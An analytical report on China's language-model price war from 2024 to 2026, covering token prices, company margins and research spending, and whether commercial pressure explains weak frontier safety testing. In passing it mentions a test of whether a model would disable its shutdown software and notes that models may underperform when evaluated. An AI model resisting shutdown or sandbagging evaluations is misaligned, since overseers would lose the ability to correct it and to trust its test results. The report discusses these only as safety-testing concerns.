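# The Chinese language-model price war and spending on AI safety

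## The price war, the missing safeguards and the rival explanations

Chinese companies have been in a price war over their large language models since May 2024. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reports that TikTok's owner ByteDance priced its model that month at what it called 99 percent below the industry average, and that Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97 percent. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in and produce text, and increasingly they also write programs and operate other software. Over the same period, most of these companies have published little about whether their models could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and outside reviewers have given them low grades for safety.

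The price war is one of several possible explanations for the missing safeguards. A company that earns almost nothing on each request has little money to spend on safety, and a company racing its rivals has little time for it. But the companies may also not know how to do the work, or nobody may require it of them.

### How companies sell models

Developers count text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and for ChatGPT 1,000 tokens come to about 750 English words. Businesses mostly buy access through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese start-ups, lists prices per million tokens on its *Models & Pricing* page, with separate charges for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes). Its V4-Pro model costs $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens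 at peak hours, and half that at other times. A customer who sends a 7,500-word contract and gets back a 750-word summary pays about 1.7 cents at peak hours and under a cent otherwise. The same job costs a third as much with the V4-Flash model.

Ordinary users often pay nothing, because DeepSeek and others offer their chatbots for free on their websites and phone apps. Some companies have also sold subscriptions. In 2024, Baidu charged 59.90 yuan (about $8) a month for its best chatbot.

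Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Other companies can then host the same model and undercut its developer. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, a commentary on Chinese AI competition, that firms accept this because free models win them developers around the world and move some of the computing onto other people's machines. Open weights also make safety depend more on what a developer tests and changes before release. The developer can monitor traffic on its own API and cut off suspicious customers, but it can't monitor or cut off people who run their own copies.

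It is harder to tell from a price list how much a company keeps from its sales. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which here is mostly the cost of running chips. In early 2025 DeepSeek published an example that assumed a rent of $2 an hour per chip. It put the cost of serving two of its models at $87,072 a day and theoretical revenue at $562,027, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. Those figures give a profit of 545 percent on cost, or a gross margin of about 85 percent. DeepSeek added that its actual revenue was much lower, partly because its website and app are free. The costs also left out research and training, as Capital Brief reported, so a company with a high gross margin can still lose money.

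Gross margin also excludes most safety spending (the money, staff, computing power and time that go into preventing severe harms). Testers' salaries and the chips they use before a release count as research expenses. Only checks that run on every customer request, such as a filter for questions about nerve agents, add to the direct cost of the service. Thin margins leave less money for testers, but investors or a parent company's shopping or advertising business can pay them instead.

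### Content controls and frontier safeguards

In China, "AI safety" covers two different kinds of work, and a company can do one well and little of the other. Content controls stop a model from producing text that Chinese rules forbid, such as obscenity and certain political content. Frontier safeguards test for and protect against severe harms from capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the model.

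*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out specific tests for content controls. It lists 31 risks, among them incitement to subvert state power, pornography, gender discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. Under its reference method of assessment, a provider builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. The provider also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, beliefs and customs. Assessors draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones, so a developer can't pass by making a model that refuses everything. The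 31 risks don't explicitly include help with building a weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control, though one could stretch "endangering national security" to cover some of that.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of a frontier safeguard, the if-then commitment. A developer promises in advance that if tests show a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it will add stronger security, limits on access and real-time monitoring. Testers usually measure the model's raw ability first. After the developer has added protections, they assess the remaining risk, often by trying to get round those protections as an attacker would. Loss of control requires another kind of test. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covers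 an experiment in which a Chinese safety group checked, among other things, whether a model would disable the software meant to shut it down.

Both jobs use banks of test questions, filters, and further training that teaches a model to refuse. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped to draft the content standard, so they know at least that kind of work. But they would need other people to judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work.

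### What outsiders can see

The low grades are based largely on what companies publish, and a company that discloses little could still have good safety practices. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters story on one count of published results, notes that companies could have run tests privately. They might withhold results because these can show attackers where a model is weak, because no customer has asked for them, or because they prefer to talk to officials. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a newsletter discussion from July 2026, describes regular informal contact between Chinese developers and regulators, which would not appear in public documents.

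Publishing a safety framework doesn't prove that a developer follows it either. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have so far done little to check whether developers do, and that companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

Outsiders can get closer to a developer's actual practice by testing the finished model, but they still see only the result. If the model answers a dangerous question, its developer may never have run the test, perhaps for lack of skill or staff, or it may have had the skill to find the problem and released the model anyway. A developer that publishes no tests may still have run some. Writing up a completed test costs little, so thin margins are a fair explanation for not running tests but a poor one for not publishing the results.

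### Three channels of commercial pressure

"The price war made them do it" bundles together three mechanisms, which need not occur together.

Lin writes of price wars that destroy margins across the whole industry. With margins that thin, a company cannot afford both testers and, say, engineers who make the model cheaper to run. But falling prices do not by themselves mean thin margins, because costs may fall just as fast. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the discounting was still going on, and cited analysts who attribute the room for further cuts partly to the falling cost of the service.

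A rich company can be as short of time for safety testing as a poor one. A developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Switching is easy because DeepSeek's API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a customer can move over without rewriting much software. Delay may also be a greater burden than the tests themselves. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about proposed American rules, reports AI lab staff as saying that most of the burden of safety testing would come from complexity, personnel and delay. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), merely expecting a rival to be faster can be enough to make a developer release a model earlier and shorten its evaluation.

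Developers get no financial reward for safety that customers don't pay for. Someone who buys cheap tokens to write code gains nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger with a pathogen, and the stranger's victims aren't customers. Economists call this an externality because the seller doesn't bear the full cost of the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a related problem mathematically, with one developer supplying several competing firms that build products on its technology. The developer may invest too little in safety because it isn't fully paid for the value its investment creates.

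Competition has the opposite effect in part of the same model, where rivalry among the product-building firms generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. That seems plausible for rude or unreliable answers, which a firm's own users notice, but much less plausible for the rare catastrophes that frontier safeguards are meant to prevent, which fall on other people.

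### The rival explanations

The most direct alternative explanation is that Chinese developers lack the know-how to build and test safeguards. Some of it is public, but some is held only by experienced staff or contained in internal results that leading developers don't release. The methods are also immature everywhere. Bengio and colleagues describe tests that fail to measure what they are supposed to, and models that underperform when someone is evaluating them, so a newcomer could easily run a poor test and believe the result. But know-how should spread quickly between Chinese companies, which, by Lin's account, are within a two-hour flight of one another and constantly poach each other's researchers. A skill that all of them lack would explain a general weakness better than lasting differences between them.

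Another possible explanation is that companies build only the safeguards the law demands, which are content controls. The same ChinaTalk contributor wrote that the Chinese government "does not seem to monitor model releases for cyber or bio capabilities", but added that official interest in closer monitoring had risen. This explanation is hard to separate from the commercial one. A law with penalties would give companies a reason to spend that their customers don't give them, but competition can also weaken a law. The American translators of the content standard doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable, because the industry is so competitive and replaces its models so fast.

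Company leaders may also spend little on preventing an AI catastrophe, even with money to spare, because they think it is unlikely or a concern for whoever has the most advanced model. Their public statements don't obviously fit this explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States, and reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the emergence of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. However, signing a voluntary commitment takes little effort, and a start-up's chief executive may not share a prominent scientist's worries.

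The last rival explanation is scarce computing power. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, place this shock at the start of the Chinese industry's recent history. Safety tests and monitoring run on the same chips that train models and serve paying customers. DeepSeek charges peak prices on weekdays from 9 am to noon and from 2 to 6 pm Beijing time, apparently to ration its machines during Chinese office hours. When chips are scarce, running tests leaves less computing time for training and customers, and having money may not help if there are no chips to rent.

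### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about which companies have better safeguards and what would happen if prices went up.

| Explanation | Who should have better safeguards | What should follow a rise in prices |
|---|---|---|
| Thin margins | Companies with healthy margins or a rich parent | More safety spending, after a lag |
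| Haste | Companies with a secure lead or loyal customers | Little change while rivals keep releasing quickly |
| No reward | Companies whose customers demand proof of safety | Extra income goes elsewhere, such as to training |
| Missing know-how | Companies with experienced safety staff | Little at first, then slow gains if they hire |
| No legal duty | Companies that sell where the law demands safeguards | No change until the law changes |
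| Different beliefs | Companies whose leaders fear severe harm | No change |
| Scarce computing power | Companies with ample chips of their own | Depends on why prices rose |

Only the thin-margins explanation clearly predicts that higher prices alone will bring better safeguards. If companies raise prices and the safeguards don't change, that counts against thin margins, the most familiar form of the "commercial pressure" explanation, but haste or the lack of reward could still be the cause. The reason for the rise also matters. Prices may rise because customers have become less sensitive to cost, which helps margins, or because chips are scarce, in which case a company could charge more and have even less computing power to spare for tests.

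Comparing companies is difficult because one company can have several advantages at once. Alibaba has its shopping business, its own cloud and a large research staff, so good safeguards there would fit explanations based on margins, computing power and know-how about equally well. A company with money and skill whose safeguards stay weak would be more informative, as would one whose margins recover while its staff, its chips and the law stay the same.

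## The price record from May 2024 to late 2026

Chinese developers cut their list prices sharply in May 2024, kept trimming them through 2025, raised some in early 2026 and began cutting again in May 2026. Even so, the average Chinese list price for 2026 is about double what it was in late 2025. Most of the well-known discounts applied to a single model, while developers kept replacing cheap models with more expensive ones.

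### May 2024

Prices were already falling before the price war began. KrASIA, which translated a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, attributes the 2023 cuts to the usual gains in efficiency and scale. Baidu, for example, cut the cost of running its Wenxin model (Ernie in English) to 1 percent of what it had been.

DeepSeek released a model called V2 on 6 May 2024, priced at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan per million tokens for Ernie 4.0. Over the next sixteen days, six other companies announced low prices.

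| Date | Company and model | List price, yuan per million tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek, V2 | 1 input, 2 output | New model |
| 11 May | Zhipu, GLM-3-Turbo | 1 | Down from 5 |
| 15 May | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | 0.8 | First published price |
| 21 May | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 0.5 | Down from 20 |
| 21 May | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free | Free to all business users |
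| 22 May | Tencent, Hunyuan-Lite | Free | Other Hunyuan models down 50 to 88 percent |
| 22 May | iFlytek, Spark3.5 Max | 21 | Spark Lite free |

ByteDance advertised its price as 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens, or 0.8 yuan per million. It claimed this was 99 percent below the industry average, which implies an average of about 80 yuan per million. But Zhipu had charged only 5 yuan per million for GLM-3-Turbo before its own cut, so ByteDance seems to have compared Doubao mainly with the most expensive models. The free offers were also more limited than they seemed. Lim notes that Baidu gave away only two light models, and iFlytek's best model still cost 26 times as much as Doubao Pro.

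Zhang Junlin, head of research and development for new technologies at Sina Weibo, told Zheng (2024), in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*, that when one company cuts its prices the others have to follow, because the models had become so similar that only price kept customers. He expected the competition to eliminate some developers. The largest companies had another reason to cut prices, because they treated the model as a "storefront", in KrASIA's word, for their cloud services. Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, pointed out that start-ups have no such business to fall back on. The start-up 01.AI refused to join the price war and kept its Yi-Large model at 20 yuan per million tokens. Its chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, said that price wars hurt everyone in them.

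Businesses were slow to respond to the price cuts at first. In *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024) at the consultancy Gartner estimated that API costs had fallen by more than 90 percent, but they expected very little short-term effect on companies. Most companies were at an early stage with the technology and had few ways to deploy it, so lower prices gave them little reason to buy.

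### From the cuts of 2025 to the increases of 2026

The next cuts drew less attention. On the last day of 2024 Alibaba's cloud business cut the price of Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, by up to 85 percent. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half in September 2025, when it released V3.2-Exp, a model that does less computation on long inputs.

By then the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, was tracking the market. Its 2025 monitoring covered 38 Chinese services and four foreign ones. According to a summary by the technology account Software Engineering 3.0 Era, in *2025 Large Model Service Performance Report*, most of the Chinese models cost less than 10 yuan per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost 33.7 yuan and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost 70.

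Meanwhile, daily token use in China rose from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion by the end of the year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to figures from the head of the National Data Administration published by the Fujian provincial government (2026). Much of the growth came from coding tools and from agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

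In early 2026 Zhipu and other companies raised some prices because demand had outgrown the supply of machines. Zhipu's later GLM-5.2 model costs $4.40 per million output tokens, or about 30 yuan, although it is far more capable than the GLM-3-Turbo of 2024. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), a report from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes a shortage of memory chips, processors and cooling equipment that began with a wave of data centre construction in August 2025. Some memory chips more than doubled in price. A developer facing such a shortage can raise prices, which rations its computing power and protects its margin, or cut them to win customers while the market is growing, and Chinese companies did both within the same half-year.

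### The second round of cuts

DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 percent in late May 2026 and, as Lin reports, made the cut permanent. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, followed with cuts of up to 99 percent on its MiMo-V2.5 models. By mid-June Tencent, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance had also cut their prices.

Of these offers, only Tencent's was a price cut in the ordinary sense. Jiang lists a cut of nearly 70 percent on an existing Tencent model, Hy-MT2-Pro, and a half-price offer on Alibaba's newest model, Qwen3.7-Max, for the midyear shopping festival. ByteDance introduced a smaller video model at half the price of its standard one, for people willing to accept a lesser model.

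The lowest prices applied only to cached input, which is text the model has recently processed. The provider can reuse the stored result and skip most of the computation. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) gives DeepSeek's new V4-Pro price for cached input as 0.025 yuan per million tokens, a fortieth of what V2 had cost. The discount saves a lot for an agent that sends the same growing history back to the model at every step, but very little for someone who submits a new document each time.

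In August, OpenAI announced price cuts of 80 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 percent on GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes both decisions to Chinese competition. That is plausible, since Sonnet 5's output price of $10 per million tokens was more than twice that of GLM-5.2, but American companies were also competing with one another.

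Liu's figures suggest that customers don't choose on price alone. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most-used models that month were Chinese, but American models took in more money. Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task. One entrepreneur in Los Angeles told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70 percent of daily work. People seem to buy cheap tokens for routine work and pay several times as much where they need a better model. A Chinese developer can therefore leave the cheapest part of the market by improving its model, which gives it a strong reason to spend any spare money on capability.

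DeepSeek began charging its higher prices during Beijing office hours in August. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, priced its new Kimi K3 high by Chinese standards, although Liu still puts its price below Claude's. More models came out in October without setting off another round of price cuts.

### What the average price measures

On 23 October 2026 CAICT reported that prices had risen markedly after a two-year price war. Its average for Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan per million tokens in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan for 2026 so far. The comparable figure for typical models released abroad in 2026 was about 117.8 yuan, still nearly nine times as high. 每日经济新闻's *中国信通院：2026年词元服务价格明显回升* (2026), a notice published the same day as the release, specifies that the 6.8 and 13.46 yuan figures are both for Chinese models.

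CAICT calls the average "normalized". The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026), explains that the institute converts each company's way of charging to a common basis for comparison. For the 2025 monitoring, staff collected prices by hand from documents that platforms publish, so the average reflects list prices and leaves out negotiated discounts. It can also rise without any company raising the price of an existing model. If a market has two models that both cost 5 yuan, and one developer replaces its model with a better one at 15, the average doubles to 10, though the other developer's customers still pay 5.

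Something like this probably explains much of the increase. By August, 95.7 percent of the models CAICT monitored could take in at least 200,000 tokens at once, up more than 76 percentage points since the end of 2025, so at least three-quarters of the sample was new or substantially changed models. The monitored models were also faster, averaging 78 tokens a second compared with 38 in 2025. CAICT cites larger models and longer inputs as reasons customers now wait longer for the first word of an answer.

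Larger models cost more to run, so a doubled price does not necessarily mean a better margin. This makes 2026 less useful for testing whether thin margins explain missing safeguards.

### One job at four dates

The table shows the price of the contract job from the previous section (10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out) on four dates. It uses the prices of DeepSeek's leading model for the first and last dates and the CAICT average for the two in between. It converts DeepSeek's dollar prices at 6.76 yuan to the dollar and applies the CAICT average to both input and output, which is crude for a job that is mostly input.

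| Period | Price used | Cost of the job in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 0.012 |
| July to December 2025 | CAICT average | 0.075 |
| 2026 to October | CAICT average | 0.148 |
| Late 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.116 at peak hours, 0.058 otherwise |

The fair comparisons are between the first and last rows and between the second and third. A customer who always used DeepSeek's leading model would pay nearly ten times as much for the job at peak hours in late 2026 as in May 2024. Even V4-Flash, the cheaper model, costs about 0.019 yuan for the job at its lowest rate, more than V2 did.

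DeepSeek's customers aren't necessarily worse off, because V4-Pro can do work that V2 would have failed at, and the price for a given quality of answer has almost certainly dropped substantially. But "Chinese AI prices have fallen 99 percent" poorly describes what customers pay or what developers earn per token.

Exchanges with the models have also grown longer. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, told Caixin that a typical exchange grew to about 10,000 tokens with the spread of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. He said the average for 2026 is above 50,000. At CAICT's average prices, 10,000 tokens cost 0.068 yuan in late 2025 and 50,000 cost 0.67 yuan in 2026. The cost rose about tenfold because the price per token roughly doubled and the exchange became five times longer.

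Some evaluators avoid this problem by pricing a finished task. Business Standard (2026) reported that a complex workload run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. These figures reflect both the price per token and the number of tokens each model uses. Buyers also have to consider who hosts the model. CAICT found that the same open-weight model could run almost twice as fast on one platform as on another, and that some outside hosts outperformed the developer's own service.

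### Cheaper computation and sales below cost

Some of the price cuts clearly passed on savings, although a price list alone doesn't show whether a company is doing that or giving money away. *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* (欧阳 and 黄, 2026) describes a loop in which lower costs allow lower prices, lower prices greatly increase use, and the extra use lowers the cost of each token again. The last step works because a chip can process many requests together, and a company with more traffic can spread its fixed costs and keep its machines busy. DeepSeek's 2024 price fits this account. By KrASIA's figures, the fund behind DeepSeek could earn up to $35.40 an hour from each server, at a gross margin above 70 percent, if the servers were fully occupied. They presumably aren't fully occupied overnight, when an idle server still costs nearly as much to own as a busy one.

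The loop also depends on chip supply growing with demand. In 2026 supply didn't keep up, which may be why use and average prices rose together. CAICT put national use in June at about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times the December level.

Other cuts are hard to explain by lower costs. Baidu cut its price to zero four hours after Alibaba's announcement, too soon for a new drop in computing costs to be the reason. Its costs had already fallen so far that it may have had room to cut, but it chose the timing and the price in response to a rival. Shopping-festival discounts and ByteDance's rebates to users of its Coze agent platform are effectively marketing expenses.

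DeepSeek's price cut of May 2026 is the most disputed case. A technician at a Beijing AI company told Global Times that the V4 models need only 27 percent of the computing power of the previous generation. That 73 percent saving does not explain the 75 percent cut to V4-Pro's price, because the model was already that efficient when DeepSeek set the original price. The technician also mentioned falling chip costs, which is hard to reconcile with Caixin's account of shortages a few weeks later.

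Another person in the industry, who was anonymous and gave no figures, told Global Times that DeepSeek's price was close to the cost of the electricity alone. If so, DeepSeek was selling at a loss, because the price didn't cover the chips, which make up most of the cost. Outsiders can't confirm this without the company's own cost figures. They can conclude from prices, at most, that businesses with other income, such as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, could afford to sell at a loss for longer than a start-up could.

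### The pace of releases

China had more than 200 large language models in May 2024, according to a state media count that Lim cites. Nikkei Asia counted 16 new Chinese models in September 2026.

The leading developers replace their models quickly. Alibaba's newest model in mid-June 2026 was Qwen3.7-Max, and by the end of August it had released Qwen3.8-Max. New versions of the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi open-weight models were all out by May. A month of safety testing would therefore take up much of the time in which a model is new enough to attract attention or sell at a premium.

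The total is weaker evidence of haste than it looks, because it covers many companies and probably counts small updates along with new systems. Developers can also test a model during training and reuse most of their tests after a minor change. One company's replacement of its leading model after a few months is stronger evidence, since the same staff have to evaluate each version.

New companies also kept entering the market. Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three that are building their own models, and compares the games developer miHoYo to Epic Games, Xiaomi to Apple and the delivery company Meituan to DoorDash. All three were already big in other parts of the technology industry, and none depends on selling tokens. Their entry makes it harder for a specialist such as Zhipu to keep its prices up, and Xiaomi's 99 percent cut was the largest of the second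 round.

By late November there were signs of a slowdown. BFM.ru's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of a Reuters story, attributes it to American restrictions on advanced chips and to stronger measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Such a slowdown might give safety testers more time, but the chip shortage causing it would also affect their tests.

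### Beijing's campaign against involution

Chinese commentators use the term *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", for this sort of competition, in which everyone works harder and charges less but nobody gets ahead. In 2025 the central government began a campaign against it. According to Lin, the government called on industries from electric vehicles to AI to compete on quality instead of price.

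It is hard to find any effect of the campaign on token prices. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Tencent and Alibaba cut prices about a year after it started and advertised the cuts heavily. Prices did rise in early 2026, which was the campaign's aim, but the shortage of computing power and the arrival of larger models are enough to explain the rise, and American companies that faced no such campaign had also been planning increases.

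Officials may not have wanted to stop the cuts. In April 2026, the head of the National Data Administration presented the growth in token use, which low prices encourage, as evidence of a new "intelligent economy". Global Times, a state newspaper, covered the June cuts as a sign of technical progress, which the government would hardly want if it regarded the prices as destructive. The newspaper quoted a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences who expected low prices to become normal as AI turned into basic infrastructure like water or electricity.

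Local governments also prolong the price war. More than thirty provincial governments are backing AI companies of their own, Lin writes, each hoping to claim credit for the next DeepSeek. Their money sustains companies that the price war would otherwise force out of the market. Beijing has spent years trying to undo similar overcapacity in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, with limited success.

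## Company accounts and the cost of safety work

Gross margins varied widely among Chinese developers during the price war. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu sold API access for slightly less than it cost to provide. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek kept about 83 percent of its API revenue as gross profit, even though its prices were among the lowest in the market. Both companies still lost money because they spent far more on research and computing than customers paid them. Investors therefore paid for most of the research and any safety testing it included.

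### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts. A Stockopedia column that month described them as squeezed by research costs and by price wars against much richer rivals. The accounts support the point about research costs much more clearly than the point about price wars.

Zhipu's two main businesses are installing models on customers' own computers, which it calls on-premises deployment, and selling API access to models in the cloud. The price war was about API access. The full-year figures in the table come from the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of Knowledge Atlas Technology, which is Zhipu's registered name. Most of the half-year figures come from 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, and the two approximate margins are calculated from the others.

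| Period | Revenue, million yuan | API margin | On-premises margin | Overall margin | Research spending, million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 312 | 3.3% | 66.0% | 56.3% | 2,195 |
| 2025 | 724 | 18.9% | 48.8% | 41.0% | 3,180 |
| January to June 2025 | 191 | −0.4% | about 59% | 50.0% | 1,595 |
| January to June 2026 | 954 | 24.6% | about 38% | 26.4% | 2,131 |

Zhipu's overall margin nearly halved between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, mainly because API sales grew from 15 percent of revenue to 87 percent, and API access still has a lower margin than on-premises installation. The price war does not appear to be the main cause, since the API margin rose by 25 percentage points over the same period. On-premises margins also fell, and Zhipu attributes the 2025 drop to the extra resources it put into delivering projects.

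Most of the recovery in Zhipu's API margin came before the large price increases of early 2026. Subtracting the first-half figures for 2025 from the full-year figures gives a margin of about 22 percent for July to December, and the margin rose only about two more points over the next six months. Yet Zhipu reported that its average API price had risen 101 percent since the start of 2026 and that its computing cost per token had fallen by about 80 percent. If both changes had applied for the whole half-year, the margin would have been above 90 percent. Presumably much of the change came late, or the cost per token leaves out a large expense, such as idle machines.

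At its present size, Zhipu could not cover its research costs by improving its margins. In the first half of 2026 it spent more than twice its revenue on research, so it would have made a heavy loss even if serving customers had cost nothing. 虎嗅 (2026) calculates in *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* that gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan from a year earlier, while research spending rose by about 540 million. 周 (2026) reports in *智谱上半年亏20亿，跑天猫卖Token能解盈利困境么？* that Zhipu says the extra research money went mainly into training models. The company's annual financial summary gives research spending as a single sum, so it doesn't show how much, if any, went into testing for severe harms.

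Investors covered the gap. Zhipu's listing raised more than HK$4.3 billion, and Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that about 70 percent of the net proceeds would go to research and development. In July 2026 the company sold more shares for about HK$31.4 billion, enough to fund more than six years of research at its early 2026 rate of spending. By then at the latest, Zhipu could have paid for a large safety team without any further revenue from its API.

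Its sales were also growing very fast. At the end of August, management put annualized revenue from its model platform at $1.6 billion, or twelve times August's revenue. The platform's revenue for that month was therefore about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as the whole company's revenue for the first half.

MiniMax's finances look similar. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) gives audited 2025 figures of $79.0 million in revenue, a 25.4 percent gross margin, $252.8 million in research spending and an adjusted net loss of $250.9 million. Gross profit was about $20 million, or about 8 percent of research spending. The gross margin covers consumer apps such as Talkie and Hailuo as well as token sales. The Chinese price war can't be the only influence on it, since 73 percent of revenue came from outside mainland China.

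### How the large companies pay for cheap models

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance can sell a model at a loss if it brings in customers for their other services. A customer who comes for a cheap model may also rent storage, databases and ordinary computing. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) described the first price cuts as a way to win such customers. Growth in China's corporate cloud market had slowed from 15.9 percent in the first half of 2023 to 9.5 percent in the second, and state telecom companies were taking market share.

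Baidu risked little revenue when it made two light models free in May 2024. According to its accounts, its cloud business took in 4.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of that year, and only 6.9 percent of that, about 324 million yuan, came from AI models and other generative AI services. Baidu gave up at most part of this generative AI revenue to protect the rest of its cloud business, which was about fourteen times as large.

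Alibaba has more ways to make the money back. It rents out computing power, designs its own chips and can send users of its apps to its shops. It earns nothing directly when someone downloads its open-weight Qwen models, but they can lead developers to its cloud. In the quarter to March 2026, AI-related products made up 30 percent of the cloud business's outside revenue, an annual rate of more than 35.8 billion yuan. That rate is about fifty times Zhipu's 2025 revenue, although it covers much more than models. The Business Times reported in July that Alibaba Cloud had told Caixin its revenue from tokens had grown more than fifteenfold since the start of 2026.

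Tencent has its games, advertising and the WeChat app, and it can find other uses for its machines. It doubled its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026, and according to Yicai, executives said that in the worst case they could rent out the AI equipment through Tencent Cloud. A company specializing in language models would have a harder time renting out excess chips.

ByteDance is private and earns most of its money from advertising on its video apps. Its Doubao model handled more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, over a third of CAICT's estimate of that month's national total. At that volume it can keep its machines busy and spread its engineering costs over many more tokens, so even its lowest prices may cover the cost of computing.

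A safety team would cost these companies a tiny share of what they spend on data centres, so thin margins are a weak excuse for not funding one, even though this evidence doesn't show whether they make or lose money on tokens. A division manager with a profit target might still refuse to pay for a safety team, but the cause would then be how the parent company allocates its money.

### DeepSeek's accounts

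DeepSeek is the clearest case of low prices with a high margin. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* put the company's revenue for January to July 2026 at about 475 million yuan, citing two people who know its finances. The Standard's *DeepSeek’s first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* says the report gave a gross margin of 82.9 percent on API sales and 44.6 percent overall. DeepSeek did not comment on these leaked figures.

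Most of the gap between the two margins is probably the cost of running the free chatbot, which uses chips but brings in almost no revenue. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, the gap amounts to about 180 million yuan over seven months.

In *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, 张 compares DeepSeek's 82.9 percent API margin with 39 percent at OpenAI in the first quarter and a forecast 63 percent at Anthropic for 2026, and concludes that DeepSeek is well ahead. But the OpenAI and Anthropic figures are company-wide. DeepSeek's company-wide margin is 44.6 percent, slightly above OpenAI's and well below Anthropic's forecast.

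An example DeepSeek published in early 2025 also showed a margin of about 85 percent, and implied sales of just over $200 million a year, as Capital Brief noted. If The Information's "tenfold" figure is right, actual revenue for 2025 was about $7 million, roughly a thirtieth of that, so even a high margin would have paid for very little.

DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan in the seven months. It also spent about 11 billion yuan renting servers and buying chips and other equipment, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025. The loss is much smaller than this spending, presumably because accountants spread the cost of purchased equipment over several years. Investors provided the money, as they did at Zhipu. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in June and almost immediately began talks about raising the same amount again.

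### The ten-month rule

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly explained the company's pricing to investors in May 2026. The most detailed account is a transcript that 虎嗅 published in July. It needs some care because software transcribed the recording, AI tidied the text, the speakers aren't distinguished, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) confirms that Liang spoke to investors that month.

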